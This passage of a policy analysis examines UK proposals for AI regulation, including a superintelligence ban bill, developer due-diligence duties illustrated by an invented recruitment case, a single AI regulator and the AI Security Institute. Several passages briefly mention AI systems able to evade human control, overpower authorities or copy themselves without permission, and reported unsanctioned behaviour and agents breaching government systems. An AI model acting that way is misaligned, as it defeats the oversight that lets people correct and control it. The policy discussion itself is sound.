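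The committee's sentence is ambiguous. It refers to very powerful systems, such as general intelligence and superintelligence, "which risk causing widespread and very serious harm". This could mean that all such systems carry that risk and should be illegal, or that only the dangerous ones should be. The second reading is more natural, and would allow a company to build artificial general intelligence if it could show that the system was safe. Ministers or the committee should say which reading they mean.

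Sobel's bill has a fair amount of support for a backbench proposal. The Next Web's *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban* (2026) describes a letter signed by about one in 20 members of both Houses. The signatories came from several parties and included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. Sobel has also written that more than 125 parliamentarians support ControlAI's call for binding regulation of the most powerful AI. That call is broader than a ban, so they may not all back his bill.

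Sobel's bill is very unlikely to become law. The government said it was not the right approach, and backbench bills rarely pass without government support because they get so little parliamentary time. The Commons scheduled the bill's second reading, its first proper debate, for 13 November. On 19 November, Cambrian News' *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (2026) previewed what it called the first debate on the subject in the Commons chamber. If that is right, MPs had not debated the bill on the 13th.

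Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, planned to call for binding rules on the most powerful systems and restrictions on "runaway machine intelligence". An MP had made a similar demand in May, asking Narayan for enforceable international standards given warnings that AI could threaten human existence. In his reply, reproduced by Westminster Brief, Narayan pointed to regulation at the point of use and the new powers over chatbots. These are useful for other reasons, but they would do very little about a system its operators could no longer control.

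### Whether keeping control means a ban

Burnham's principle that humans must always keep control of AI resembles a ban on uncontrollable systems and would rule out some of the same things. Both Burnham and the committee should oppose the release of a system if people could not stop it or tell when it was going wrong.

The committee's proposal applies earlier, because it would ban developing a system with the *capacity* to evade control. If a company built one and kept it in a secure data centre where staff could switch it off, Burnham's principle would arguably allow this for as long as the safeguards worked. The committee would prohibit it, on the view that nobody should run an experiment that could end in disaster.

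They also differ over systems that obey their owners. A superintelligence might remain under human control, but its owner might want to use it to overwhelm the police, the army or the government. Sobel's bill covers this case because its test includes whether a system could "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities responsible for the country's security. The committee's reference to widespread harm could cover it too. Burnham's wish to keep AI away from bad actors is also relevant, though it would not stop a company from building the system.

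If Sobel is right that nobody knows how to control superintelligence, applying the government's principle consistently would mean not building it for now, and ministers would be close to supporting a ban, even if they didn't call it one. If researchers later found a reliable method of control, Burnham's principle would permit superintelligence, but Sobel's bill would still prohibit it unless the system also lost the ability to overpower the authorities.

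A principle also doesn't settle who decides whether a company has kept control of its system. Without legislation, the company can say that it has and continue. Under the bill, prosecutors and courts could act against the company if it was wrong.

### Defining and enforcing the bans

Most of the use bans would be fairly easy to enforce, because the organisations using the tools are in Britain. A police force, school or employer could not avoid a ban on emotional inference by buying the software from abroad. The law would need clear definitions, but judges already decide similar questions, such as whether a practice is misleading or data processing is fair.

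Rules are harder to enforce against foreign companies with few British customers. In 2022 the Information Commissioner's Office fined Clearview AI, an American company that had collected billions of face images from the internet, £7.5 million. Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans such untargeted scraping. Clearview argued that UK law did not apply because it sold only to foreign law enforcement and security agencies, and a tribunal agreed in 2023. A higher tribunal sided with the regulator in October 2025, more than three years after the fine, and sent the case back for further argument. A ban would make the rule clearer, but it would not make an unwilling foreign company pay a fine.

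The ban on powerful systems is hard to define because nobody has built a superintelligence to measure. ControlAI has used two definitions. An earlier proposal by Sobel, described in ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, would have let ministers shut down data centres as a last resort in an AI emergency. It defined superintelligence as AI that can compromise national security on its own, escape human oversight "and upend international stability". The bill's definition leaves out international stability and focuses on the power to defeat human authorities.

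Both definitions depend on what a system can do, which is sensible because a limit based on size or computing power would soon be out of date. But a developer may only find out what a system can do after building it, which is too late if the system is as dangerous as Sobel fears. The rules on precursors therefore matter more than the definition of superintelligence. They would have to specify the warning signs in ordinary models, such as an ability to improve or copy themselves without permission, and when work must stop.

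Some current systems might be close to the threshold for a ban, wherever Parliament set it. Cambrian News reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have disclosed unsanctioned behaviour by their systems, and that AI agents have breached government systems in Australia and the United States. A ban on any AI with some capacity to evade control could make today's leading models illegal. The committee presumably does not intend this, since it also requires a risk of widespread and very serious harm. Courts would need to know how likely that harm had to be.

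A British ban would have some effect, but companies could seriously weaken it by moving their work abroad. Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that many of the teams working on Gemini, Google's main AI model, are at DeepMind in King's Cross. This is hard to reconcile with his later argument that companies cannot build frontier models in Britain. A ban could apply to those researchers and to any British data centre that ran a prohibited system. However, Google could move the researchers to California, and Britain would lose jobs and expertise without making the technology any safer.

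Banning the supply of superintelligence to British customers would not solve this either, because a system that escaped from a laboratory abroad could attack British networks even if nobody in Britain had bought it.

Supporters of the bill accept that they need other countries, above all the United States. The Office of Senator Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* describes a parallel American bill. Under it, a new agency would monitor frontier models at every stage, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. Companies that broke the rules could face the "corporate death penalty". Pinsent Masons thought the American bill was unlikely to get far because the Trump administration and the Republican majority in Congress favour rapid AI development.

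Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, has called for international red lines on AI (Stanciuc, 2026). In a Lords debate on 29 January, Lord Hunt said that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, would advocate a pause in AI development if other companies and countries joined in (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Hassabis's condition shows why a British ban would do most good as part of an international agreement. The ban would let ministers assure other governments that developers in Britain were already bound.

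A wider deal would also need a way to detect violations. Training a powerful model takes many specialised chips and a lot of electricity, so inspectors might be able to find the data centres and check how they are used. The work on hardware that Narayan promised in October could therefore help whether ministers want a ban or only a compact on human control, because other countries would have little reason to trust either without a way to check compliance.

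## Whether developers should carry legal duties before and after release

Most uses of AI would stay legal under the Bill proposed by the Joint Committee on Human Rights, so its bans would probably affect fewer people than the duties it would place on the remaining uses. UK law now applies mainly when an organisation starts using an AI system, which the committee says leaves responsibility with users instead of designers. The committee also says large developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability to deployers, who often have less money and are worse placed to spot risks or prevent harm.

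The committee wants everyone in the supply chain to have a legal duty of due diligence: to look for, prevent and reduce foreseeable harm. How much each company had to do would depend on its role and the seriousness of the risk. The UN human rights office wants similar requirements for developers, data brokers, infrastructure providers and deployers, according to CADE's *UN rights office calls for stronger human rights checks on AI systems*.

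### An illustration: the carer's CV

Suppose a care company advertises 40 jobs and receives 900 applications. It screens them with a tool that a small software firm built on a large American developer's general-purpose language model. The tool scores each CV out of 100, and the company's recruiter rejects almost everyone below 60. One experienced carer scores 41 because she spent four years at home with her children. The job does not require an unbroken career, so the gap should not have lowered her score. Marking applicants down for such gaps will also exclude more women than men, since women take more of these breaks.

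The people and numbers here are invented, but real recruitment tools have had similar faults. In 2024 the Information Commissioner's Office audited companies that supply these tools and made almost 300 recommendations. Some tools let employers filter out applicants with certain protected characteristics, and some inferred people's sex and ethnicity from their names.

Any of the three companies could have caused the carer's low score. The developer's model might have learned a bias against career breaks from its training data. The software firm might have told the model to reward continuous employment, or the employer might have selected that option. The carer would get the same rejection email in each case.

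### Who answers for the mistake now

Legal responsibility for discrimination by AI recruitment tools falls mostly on the employer. The Equality Act covers recruitment, and an employer can be liable for indirect discrimination even if it did not intend to discriminate and did not understand its software. Ministers support this arrangement. In written evidence that Baroness Chakrabarti read to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, Narayan's department said that "organisations deploying AI remain accountable for discriminatory outputs".

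This greatly helps the carer because she does not have to work out which company caused the problem. Employment tribunals also charge no fee and rarely make the loser pay the winner's costs. But she has to suspect the software and then find evidence that it puts women at a disadvantage.

The software firm's position is less clear. The Equality Act can apply to a company that acts as the employer's agent or knowingly helps the employer to discriminate, but a firm that was unaware of the bias could deny doing either. In 2024 a federal judge in California allowed a jobseeker, Derek Mobley, to sue the software company Workday on the theory that it had acted as an agent for employers. The judge did not decide whether Workday had discriminated, and a British tribunal would not have to follow the ruling.

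The carer would have even less chance against the developer. She has no contract with the developer, which may never have seen her CV, and negligence law rarely compensates purely financial losses. Very little of the existing law on equality, privacy and other harms would help her, although Narayan was right to tell the Joint Committee on Human Rights that developers are subject to it.

A contract between the companies could not remove the carer's claim against her would-be employer, but it could determine who ultimately paid. A developer's standard terms may limit what it owes if the model goes wrong and make its customers responsible for checking the results. OpenAI's 2025 usage policies, for example, prohibited customers from automating high-stakes employment decisions without human review. The rule is sensible, but a customer who breaks it will find it harder to blame OpenAI.

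The barrister Louise Hooper told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the law mostly leaves businesses to agree reasonable terms between themselves. She thought it was "utterly inappropriate" for huge multinational developers to make deployers pay for the developers' own mistakes. English courts can strike down unreasonable limits on liability in standard terms, but they may not be able to do so if the contract is governed by California law.

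A powerful customer can insist on better terms. Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that government departments buy software using standard contracts with mandatory clauses, and manage risks to privacy, security and fairness in a standardised way. The care company would have no such bargaining power over an American AI developer, and the small software firm would have little.

Even if the software firm promised to cover the employer's losses, it might not have the money. Hooper told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that American insurers were asking regulators to let them exclude widespread AI liabilities because they could not quantify the risk. She worried that when a public body was the customer, taxpayers would end up paying.

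### When the deployer is at fault

Mary-Ann Stephenson, chair of the Equality and Human Rights Commission, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights about an Uber Eats driver who could not log on for work because facial recognition software failed to recognise him. The software was worse at recognising black faces. He found it very hard to resolve the problem without going to court, which he could not have afforded without the commission's help. Uber had built the check on Microsoft's technology, but the driver's claim was against Uber. They settled in 2024, so the tribunal never ruled on who was responsible.

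In Stephenson's other example, the deployer seems more at fault. HMRC, the tax authority, tried to stop child benefit for people it thought had left the country, but in 63% of cases they had not left permanently. She told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the data had problems, because people might have returned across the Irish land border or never taken their flights. The developer of a good model could not have prevented these errors if HMRC gave it bad travel records. Deployers therefore need duties of their own, as the committee proposes.

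### Sorting the tool by risk

Under the committee's Bill, someone would first have to decide how risky the recruitment tool was. It should probably count as high-risk, because it influences who gets work and can discriminate against thousands of people. The EU AI Act avoids some disputes over classification by listing high-risk uses, including software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates.

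A list would be useful in Britain too, because companies have an incentive to describe their products as harmless. The software firm could say its tool just helps recruiters organise CVs. The EU exempts some tools that do narrow administrative tasks, but not those that profile people, so this tool would still count as high-risk.

The underlying model is harder to classify. The Ada Lovelace Institute points out that when one model has many uses, it is harder to decide who should be responsible for each risk. The developer may not know that anyone is using its model for recruitment. A law that applied only to the final use would cover the recruitment tool but might not address a fault in the model that also affected hundreds of other products.

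### Approval before anyone uses it

If the tool counted as high-risk, the software firm would need approval before selling it, and the employer might need approval before using it. The committee's test, which Rijo quotes, is whether a system poses "a high risk of causing harm to human rights".

Britain has nothing like this for recruitment software. The closest equivalent is in data protection law, which requires organisations to consult the Information Commissioner's Office about some high-risk uses of personal data. William Malcolm, who is in charge of regulatory risk there, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the office has "no veto as such". Narayan has defended relying mainly on checks after release, and has not said he would support prior approval.

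Approval would also be difficult to keep up to date. Suppose an official approved the carer's tool in March and the developer replaced the model in June. The new model might treat career breaks differently, even if the software firm had changed nothing. Companies might wait months to fix known faults if every update needed fresh approval, but the approval would soon mean very little if no updates did. Regulators could approve a range of changes in advance, as medical device regulators have begun to do.

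Even with that change, prior approval may be excessive for recruitment. It is easier to justify for a police or benefits tool, because a mistake could deprive someone of their liberty or their only income. Being rejected for one job is usually less serious, though the case for approval is stronger if many employers use the same tool and it rejects the same people each time.

### What each company would have to check

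The due diligence duty matters more in this example because it would apply to all three companies and continue after the tool goes on sale. The committee proposes that the duty vary with each company's role, but the tasks below are only illustrations.

| | What it answers for now | What due diligence might require |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its own handling of personal data, and whatever it promises customers | Test the model for bias in foreseeable uses, disclose its weaknesses and warn customers about changes |
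| Software firm | Its contract with the employer, and possibly discrimination if it acted as an agent or knowingly helped | Test the tool on realistic CVs, compare results for different groups and correct faults |
| Employer | Discrimination against applicants, and its use of their data | Check that the tool suits the job, train recruiters and monitor who gets rejected |

The software firm's tests would be especially valuable because many employers cannot detect bias on their own. A café with 20 applicants could not tell whether its hiring tool was unfair to women or the month's results were due to chance. A software firm with 200 customers could combine their results and find out. This is the best practical argument for moving duties up the supply chain to developers.

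Good records of developers' choices would help too. David Leslie told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that people need to be able to see the human choices behind an AI system as well as the technology. In the carer's case, a note explaining why the software firm chose to reward continuous employment would probably be more useful than the model's code. Without such records, each company could blame the others, and Lord Murray foresaw "very complex causation arguments".

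A developer's ability to act after release would depend on how it released the model. If customers used the model through the developer's own servers, the developer could monitor and correct problems or cut off a customer. If the software firm had downloaded an open-weight model, the developer could not recall it, so the developer's duties would have to concentrate on testing and documentation before release.

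Parliament would also have to fit a due diligence duty carefully with existing equality law. A company can take every reasonable precaution and still produce a biased tool. The employer is currently liable for indirect discrimination even if it was careful, unless it can justify the practice. If the AI Bill made due diligence a complete defence, the carer could be worse off than she is now. The new duty should add to her existing claim without replacing it.

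### Telling the carer about the tool

The committee wants an obligation to say when AI is in use and to give "a full and comprehensible explanation of what it is being used for", in the wording Rijo quotes. The obligation would apply to AI that can significantly affect people. The care company could meet much of it with a few sentences in its job advert.

The EU AI Act largely closes the gap that Ellen Lefley of JUSTICE described, in which people have no right to know that AI influenced a human's decision. The Act will require employers to tell applicants when a high-risk system makes or helps to make a decision about them. If the decision significantly affects someone, they can also ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main reasons for the result. The carer would need both the notice and the explanation, because she could know that the company used AI without knowing that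 it had marked her down for raising children.

Companies sometimes object that such explanations would reveal trade secrets. Hooper told the Joint Committee on Human Rights not to be "hoodwinked" by this argument. She thought the public needed to know that a company was using AI, what information went into it, what the company did with it and whether anyone had tested the results for human rights problems. Courts and the Information Commissioner's Office already know how to handle confidential information.

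Hooper also wanted to strengthen the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, under which government bodies publish details of their algorithms. It is already mandatory as a matter of policy, but she said departments were not recording every tool, so it needed a basis in statute. This would help people claiming benefits, but it would not cover the carer, because her employer is a private company.

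### What the 2025 Act changed

The carer's rights under data protection law depend largely on how the recruiter uses the score. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 counts a decision as automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement". If the recruiter read the carer's CV and seriously considered overruling the tool, the decision would not count as automated. If the recruiter rejected everyone who scored below 60 without reading their CVs, it probably would, even though a person entered the rejections.

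Under the old limits, an employer with thousands of applications could already argue that automatic shortlisting was necessary for a contract. Now it can rely on almost any of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data, including its own legitimate interests. Stricter limits still apply to sensitive data such as health information.

This can produce odd results. If the carer wrote on her CV that she had taken four years off to raise her children, the looser rules would usually apply. If she wrote that she had been recovering from cancer, the tool would be using health data, and the company would need a much stronger legal basis to reject her automatically.

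The employer must still tell the carer about an automated decision and let her challenge it. Narayan relied on these safeguards when he told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the Act "was not a removal of any rights". That is hard to accept, because people previously had a right not to be subject to most of these decisions. The carer can now ask someone to reconsider her rejection, but she may not be able to object to being rejected automatically.

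The new rules on automated decisions came into force on 5 February 2026. Since 19 June, organisations have also had to give people a way to complain to them directly about their use of personal data, and must acknowledge complaints within 30 days. In February, Malcolm told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that his office was still waiting for ministers to put before Parliament the regulations needed for the code of practice on AI and automated decisions.

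Malcolm also said that it is often hard to see where in the supply chain an automated decision takes place, or even whether it happens in the UK. In the carer's case, the model calculates the score, the software firm sets the scale and the employer chooses the cut-off of 60. The employer's cut-off turns the score into a rejection, but the rejection also depends on the model's score and the firm's scale.

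The committee wants clearer rules on human involvement, and the 2025 Act already lets ministers make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement. Ministers could specify that a recruiter who spends three seconds on each CV is not meaningfully involved, without waiting for an AI Bill. The regulations would not cover decisions that a human properly made with AI's advice.

### Getting compensation

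The carer would probably still want to sue the employer, since it is the company she knows and it rejected her. The question is whether the law should also let her sue the companies behind the tool, or at least let the employer recover some of what it pays her from them.

Lefley compared AI to knives in her evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights. The law bans the manufacture of some knives, restricts who can buy others and punishes people who use them to cause harm. Each person in the chain has a different duty, and a shopkeeper's duty still applies when someone else uses the knife to cause harm. Handley Gill, a consultancy that submitted written evidence, was also concerned about unclear liability and about "black box" tools that people cannot properly question.

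Data protection law already lets a victim recover full compensation from any one of the companies responsible for damage from the same use of personal data. The companies can then divide the cost among themselves. An AI Bill could copy this arrangement and stop developers from using contracts to avoid their share. The carer would then not have to prove which company caused the tool to mark down applicants for career breaks.

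A rejected job applicant would still have to show some initial evidence of discrimination, as equality law requires, and this can be very difficult. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Meister v Speech Design* that a rejected applicant had no right to see information about who got the job, but that a court could treat an employer's refusal to disclose anything as part of the evidence of discrimination. An AI Bill could go further by requiring companies to disclose their test results and letting a tribunal assume that a company was partly responsible if it had not done any tests.

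### What the EU requires, and when

The committee says the EU AI Act "may provide a useful point of departure" for due diligence, according to Rijo. For high-risk systems, the Act puts the heaviest duties on the "provider", the company that develops the system and puts it on the market under its own name. The provider must manage risks, check its data, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. It must also monitor the system after sale and report serious incidents. Employers that use the system must follow its instructions, monitor it, keep its logs and assign trained people to oversee it.

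EU providers of recruitment software assess their own products, declare them compliant and register them in a public database, and they do not need an official's permission to sell them. The committee's plan for prior approval is therefore stricter than the EU's approach, at least if an independent body would do the approving.

The EU originally planned to apply these duties from 2 August 2026. Janis Wong of the Law Society told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in December 2025 that companies were worried that standards and guidance were missing. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone the duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by safety rules, such as machinery. The delay gives Britain more time to learn from the rules, but there will be little evidence about how well they work until 2028.

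Another problem is that simply copying the EU Act's division of responsibility would put most of the work on one of the smaller companies in the chain, when the committee's complaint was about the power of the largest ones. In the carer's case, the "provider" would be the small software firm, because it turned a general-purpose model into a recruitment tool. The American developer would have lighter duties, mainly to give the firm information about the model's abilities and limits, which it has had to do for models on the EU market since August 2025.

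The EU Act would not compensate the carer either. The EU considered a separate law to make compensation claims over AI easier to prove, but dropped it in 2025. Its new rules on defective products apply from 9 December 2026. They cover software, but only for losses such as injury, damaged property or lost data. Across the EU, a rejected applicant will still rely mainly on ordinary discrimination law.

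### What Meta and Microsoft told the committee

Microsoft was fairly supportive of legal duties. Ginny Badanes, who runs its Tech for Society programme, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights on 25 February 2026 that people deserve to know when AI has materially affected decisions about jobs. She said "responsibility follows meaningful control", and that developers, deployers and platforms all have a role. She recommended risk-based obligations, workable across countries, for powerful and high-impact systems. This was one of two recommendations she gave when Sir Desmond Swayne asked what she would propose in the committee's place.

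Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer for policy, was more guarded. When Baroness Chakrabarti asked who should be responsible if a model gave someone bad legal advice or manipulated them, he said he "would not feel comfortable expressing a view on what the right legal framework is". But he thought a court would need to consider which company was best placed to prevent the harm, which is very close to the committee's principle.

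Microsoft's idea of control differs slightly and could leave developers with less responsibility. Meta releases some of its models openly, and Sherman described them to the Joint Committee on Human Rights as a "glass box" that anyone can examine. If the carer's tool used one of these models, Meta would have no control over the tool when it rejected her. Meta might then have little responsibility under Badanes's principle, but under the committee's it could still be responsible for any bias it should have found before release.

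Microsoft and Meta both said they already do much of what a due diligence duty might require. Badanes told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that Microsoft tests its systems separately for different groups and gives sensitive uses extra human review. Sherman said Meta assesses risks before changing its products and hires people to look for biased answers. These practices are useful but voluntary, so the companies can drop them when they become inconvenient. A law would make them harder to drop and force less careful competitors to adopt them.

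Narayan appeared later that afternoon and was less definite about developers' duties than Badanes had been. Chakrabarti asked whether anyone had to meet conditions, such as disclosure or an impact assessment, before putting AI to use. Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that he did not have "a single answer across the whole range of regimes". The criminal law already holds developers responsible if their models can produce child sexual abuse material, but ministers have not proposed anything similar for discrimination.

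### The cost to small firms

The committee says that regulation should not put unjustified burdens on businesses, but some of its proposals would be expensive. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that complying with the AI Act would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for a high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 to verify compliance. Those costs seem manageable, but a supporting study found that a company without a quality management system might have to spend €193,000 to €330,000 setting one up. A company as large as Meta could easily absorb that expense, but it could put a ten-person software firm out of business.

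Badanes told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that different rules in different countries were complicated, but that "we are big companies; we will figure it out". Small firms cannot be as confident of coping, and large developers might even benefit if these competitors gave up.

Small technology companies also suffer under the present arrangement, because they may carry the risk of faults in models that they did not build and cannot fully examine. ACT (2025), a trade association for such companies, told the inquiry that small firms benefit from knowing how the law divides risk and liability. It also said that companies with the knowledge and ability to reduce risks should have appropriate incentives to do so. Its members would presumably welcome more duties on the developers whose models they use, but be less keen on duties of their own.

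The harm from doing nothing is easier to overlook because it falls on people like the carer. She might lose a few months' wages, a serious loss for her but perhaps too small to interest a solicitor. To use invented figures, suppose the software firm had 200 customers, each with 900 applicants, and its tool wrongly rejected one person in 100, or 1,800 people in all. Even at the highest estimate, a quality management system would cost the firm less than €200 for each of them. The system might not catch the fault, but if it did, a large bill for one firm could be small compared with the harm prevented.

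Parliament could reduce small firms' costs by making developers do more of the testing. A developer could test its model once for common kinds of bias and share the results with every customer, which would be much cheaper than having hundreds of small firms repeat the same tests. A software firm using the model would then only need to check what it had added. British firms that sell recruitment tools in the EU will have to do most of this by December 2027 anyway, so similar British rules would cost them little extra.

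Recruitment would be a good place to introduce disclosure and due diligence before deciding whether to require prior approval. Employers could start telling applicants about their use of AI almost immediately, and the software firms' test results would show how common cases like the carer's are. If many tools still discriminated after a year or two, ministers would have a much better reason to require approval and a clearer idea of what approvers should look for.

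## Whether to create a single AI regulator

Someone would have to check that the software firm had tested its recruitment tool and that employers had told applicants about it. The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants Parliament to create a "single, independent AI oversight body" where people could take any concern about AI. The body would monitor harms, write codes of practice, set transparency requirements and penalise companies that broke the rules. Alex Sobel, the committee's chair, said it should also set policy, and Rijo reports that it could take systems off the market.

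Ministers normally set policy and leave regulators to apply it, so Sobel was probably thinking of the codes of practice, which would contain most of the law's detail.

The new body would be the only one dedicated to AI, but it could not replace the existing regulators. If a bank's AI system leaked customers' records, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) and the financial regulators would still have to deal with it. The Joint Committee on Human Rights complains in its summary that nobody co-ordinates AI regulation, so co-ordination is presumably part of the new body's job. But the committee does not explain in the summary or its press release who would take the lead when two regulators had powers over the same case. Without a clear lead, companies could face two investigations, and each regulator could send victims to the other.

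### What three existing regulators can do

At least 13 regulators already have some responsibility for AI. On 4 February 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights questioned representatives of three of them: William Malcolm of the ICO, Andrew Breeze of Ofcom, and Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC).

| | What it covers | Main powers | Main limits | Money and staff |
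|---|---|---|---|---|
| EHRC | Discrimination and human rights | Investigate organisations, examine the data behind a system and support people's court cases | Cannot fine anyone for discrimination | £17.1 million a year, from the government |
| ICO | Personal data in every sector | Order an organisation to stop using data, or fine it up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Covers only personal data | Mostly fees from organisations that use personal data |
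| Ofcom | Online safety, broadcasting, telecoms and post | Fine online services up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, or ask a court to block them | No powers over the models behind a service | About 100 technology experts and 60 AI experts |

None of the three can approve or veto an AI product before release, but the ICO can sometimes, in effect, block one afterwards. In October 2023 it threatened to stop Snapchat from using personal data for its My AI chatbot. It dropped the case the following year, after the company assessed the risks more thoroughly. Italy's data regulator went further under a very similar law, and OpenAI suspended ChatGPT there for about four weeks in 2023.

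The ICO is also gaining useful powers under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Malcolm told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the ICO would be able to compel witnesses and make a company pay for an outside expert's technical report on its system, which he said would help the ICO "look under the hood" for bias. The need for these powers would have been a large part of the case for a new regulator if the ICO were not gaining them.

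### What the regulators asked for

Stephenson's main request was for money. The EHRC's budget was £17.1 million in 2012, which was then the minimum it needed to do its legal duties, and it was the same when she gave evidence. She told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that this amounted to a 35% cut over ten years, during which the EHRC had also taken on new work. She expected a small cost-of-living increase in the next financial year. Ministers had promised to discuss regulators' future needs before the 2025 spending review, but she said they never did so with the EHRC.

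With more money, Stephenson would look at AI in social security and criminal justice, where regulation is weaker, and help other regulators understand equality law. The EHRC had already used AI to group more than 50,000 consultation responses by theme before staff reviewed them. She said that without AI, the work would have taken several years or cost several hundred thousand pounds.

If the EHRC's £17.1 million now buys 35% less than it used to, restoring its old spending power would take about £9 million more a year. That is not much for a government with AI contracts worth a reported £3.35 billion, and ministers could provide it without a new law.

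The other two regulators complained much less. Malcolm said the ICO could "always use more to do more", but worked within its budget and concentrated on where it could have the most impact. Breeze told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that Ofcom had enough resources and that the biggest difficulty was the pace of change. Even so, Ofcom has to oversee an estimated 150,000 online services, or about 2,500 for each of its AI experts.

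Computer Weekly reported that a lack of resources was the regulators' biggest obstacle. This fairly summarises Stephenson's evidence, but it overstates how worried Malcolm and Breeze were. Their organisations get most of their funding from fees, so a general increase in government money for regulators would be rather poorly targeted.

All three were fairly satisfied with their powers. Stephenson said she lacked capacity more than powers to deal with biased AI, and Malcolm said the ICO could intervene where it needed to. When Lord Alton asked whether some AI harms fell outside everyone's remit, Breeze told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that "nothing immediately springs to mind".

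He then gave two examples. The first was the gap in the Online Safety Act over chatbots, which also affected some image generators. The second was legal misinformation aimed at adults, which no British organisation regulated as far as he knew. Parliament left that second gap deliberately because it did not want Ofcom policing lawful speech, so an AI regulator could not close it unless MPs changed their minds. Malcolm accepted that there were "open questions" about foundation models, the general-purpose models that companies build other products on.

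### Whether they wanted a new body

Baroness Chakrabarti said the committee had received a lot of evidence in favour of a dedicated AI regulator. She compared AI with medicines, a comparison she later repeated to Narayan, and said no developed country would manage without a medicines regulator, even though other regulators deal with privacy and human rights.

Breeze told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that whether to create a single AI regulator depended on whether AI was more like medicines or electricity. Countries usually leave each sector to deal with the effects of a general-purpose technology such as electricity, rather than regulating the technology as a whole. He thought Ofcom had a good grasp of its own sectors, and he would want any co-ordinating body to delegate work to Ofcom where Ofcom had the expertise.

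Stephenson called whether to create a single AI regulator a "live debate". She said that AI was "not one thing" and that the government should first give existing regulators enough money to do their jobs and work together. Malcolm did not say whether there should be a new body. When the committee later asked about the Framework Convention, he said only that any oversight body should be independent.

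Computer Weekly reports that the regulators favoured a co-ordinating body over a single "super-regulator". In the transcript, however, Breeze discussed a co-ordinating body only as a possibility, and nobody proposed one. The regulators were cautious about a new body, but none of them said it would be a mistake. Their caution is weaker evidence against one than it seems, because few organisations welcome a new rival.

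The ICO, Ofcom, the Competition and Markets Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority already co-ordinate some of their work through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. They share research and advise companies, and they recently gathered evidence about AI agents. The forum is voluntary and cannot give its members orders. The EHRC is not a member, though it joined a one-off project on fairness in AI.

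When Sobel asked whether this left any gaps, Breeze told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the forum could take more members but that four was "about right", because a larger group is harder to co-ordinate. Four is sensible for a discussion group, but it leaves out most of the 13 regulators, including the equality regulator.

### The AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models and researches ways to make them safer. Narayan (2026) said in an October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, that it has more than a hundred technical experts. AISI has found that recent open-weight models were about as good at cyberattacks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. It has also studied how chatbots persuade people.

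The AI Security Institute (AISI) does very little about most of the human rights committee's examples. When ministers changed its name from the AI Safety Institute in February 2025, they said it would not focus on bias. They did not need Parliament's agreement, because AISI is part of a government department and was not set up by an Act of Parliament. A future minister could change its purpose again, or close it, without Parliament's agreement.

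AISI still needs developers' consent to test unreleased models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes how fragile this arrangement is. In September the White House asked the leading American companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days, but neither AISI nor the British government had the legal power to demand it.

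AISI also cannot make companies act on its findings. Onwurah pointed out to Narayan that AISI, in its December 2025 report, had found ways round the safeguards of every system it tested.

In 2024 Peter Kyle promised a law on testing that would also have made AISI independent of his department, but it never appeared. In February 2026 Onwurah asked Narayan whether AISI would get a statutory footing. Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that AISI's access to unreleased models was "unparalleled globally" and that he had "seen no reason to suggest that its institutional design requires reform", though he would keep the question under review.

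The 17 days in September are a reason to look at it again, because another government interrupted that access with a request.

A legal right of access would have helped only to a limited extent. If Britain had ordered an American company to hand over a model while the White House was asking it not to, the company would probably have refused Britain and might have delayed the model's release there. Google DeepMind would find this harder, because many of its researchers are in London, but ministers would still have to decide whether testing a model was worth losing access to it for a while.

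Companies might also become less open with AISI if it could punish them. Aviation deals with a similar problem by separating investigation from enforcement. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch finds out why a plane crashed without blaming anyone, and the Civil Aviation Authority enforces the rules. AISI could similarly have a legal right to test models while another body decided what to do about the results.

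In its press release, the Joint Committee on Human Rights lists AISI's lack of statutory power among the flaws in the present system, but does not say whether AISI should join the new regulator or stay separate. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee includes the lack of legal access to models among the ten gaps it identifies. However, it does not want simply to turn AISI into a regulator, because it wants to protect AISI's voluntary relationships with companies and ability to attract experts.

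Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI could instead help British firms that check AI systems become trusted suppliers. AISI would set requirements for these firms, and a separate accreditation service would certify them. This would increase the number of people able to test AI without giving AISI enforcement powers. They acknowledge that AISI would need a wider mandate, and warn against overstretching its technical staff.

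### More money for existing regulators

The quickest option is to strengthen existing regulators, which understand their sectors, have legal powers and could start using extra money within months. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends this, along with a plan to close known gaps. It argues that a law on frontier AI would be justified only alongside those steps.

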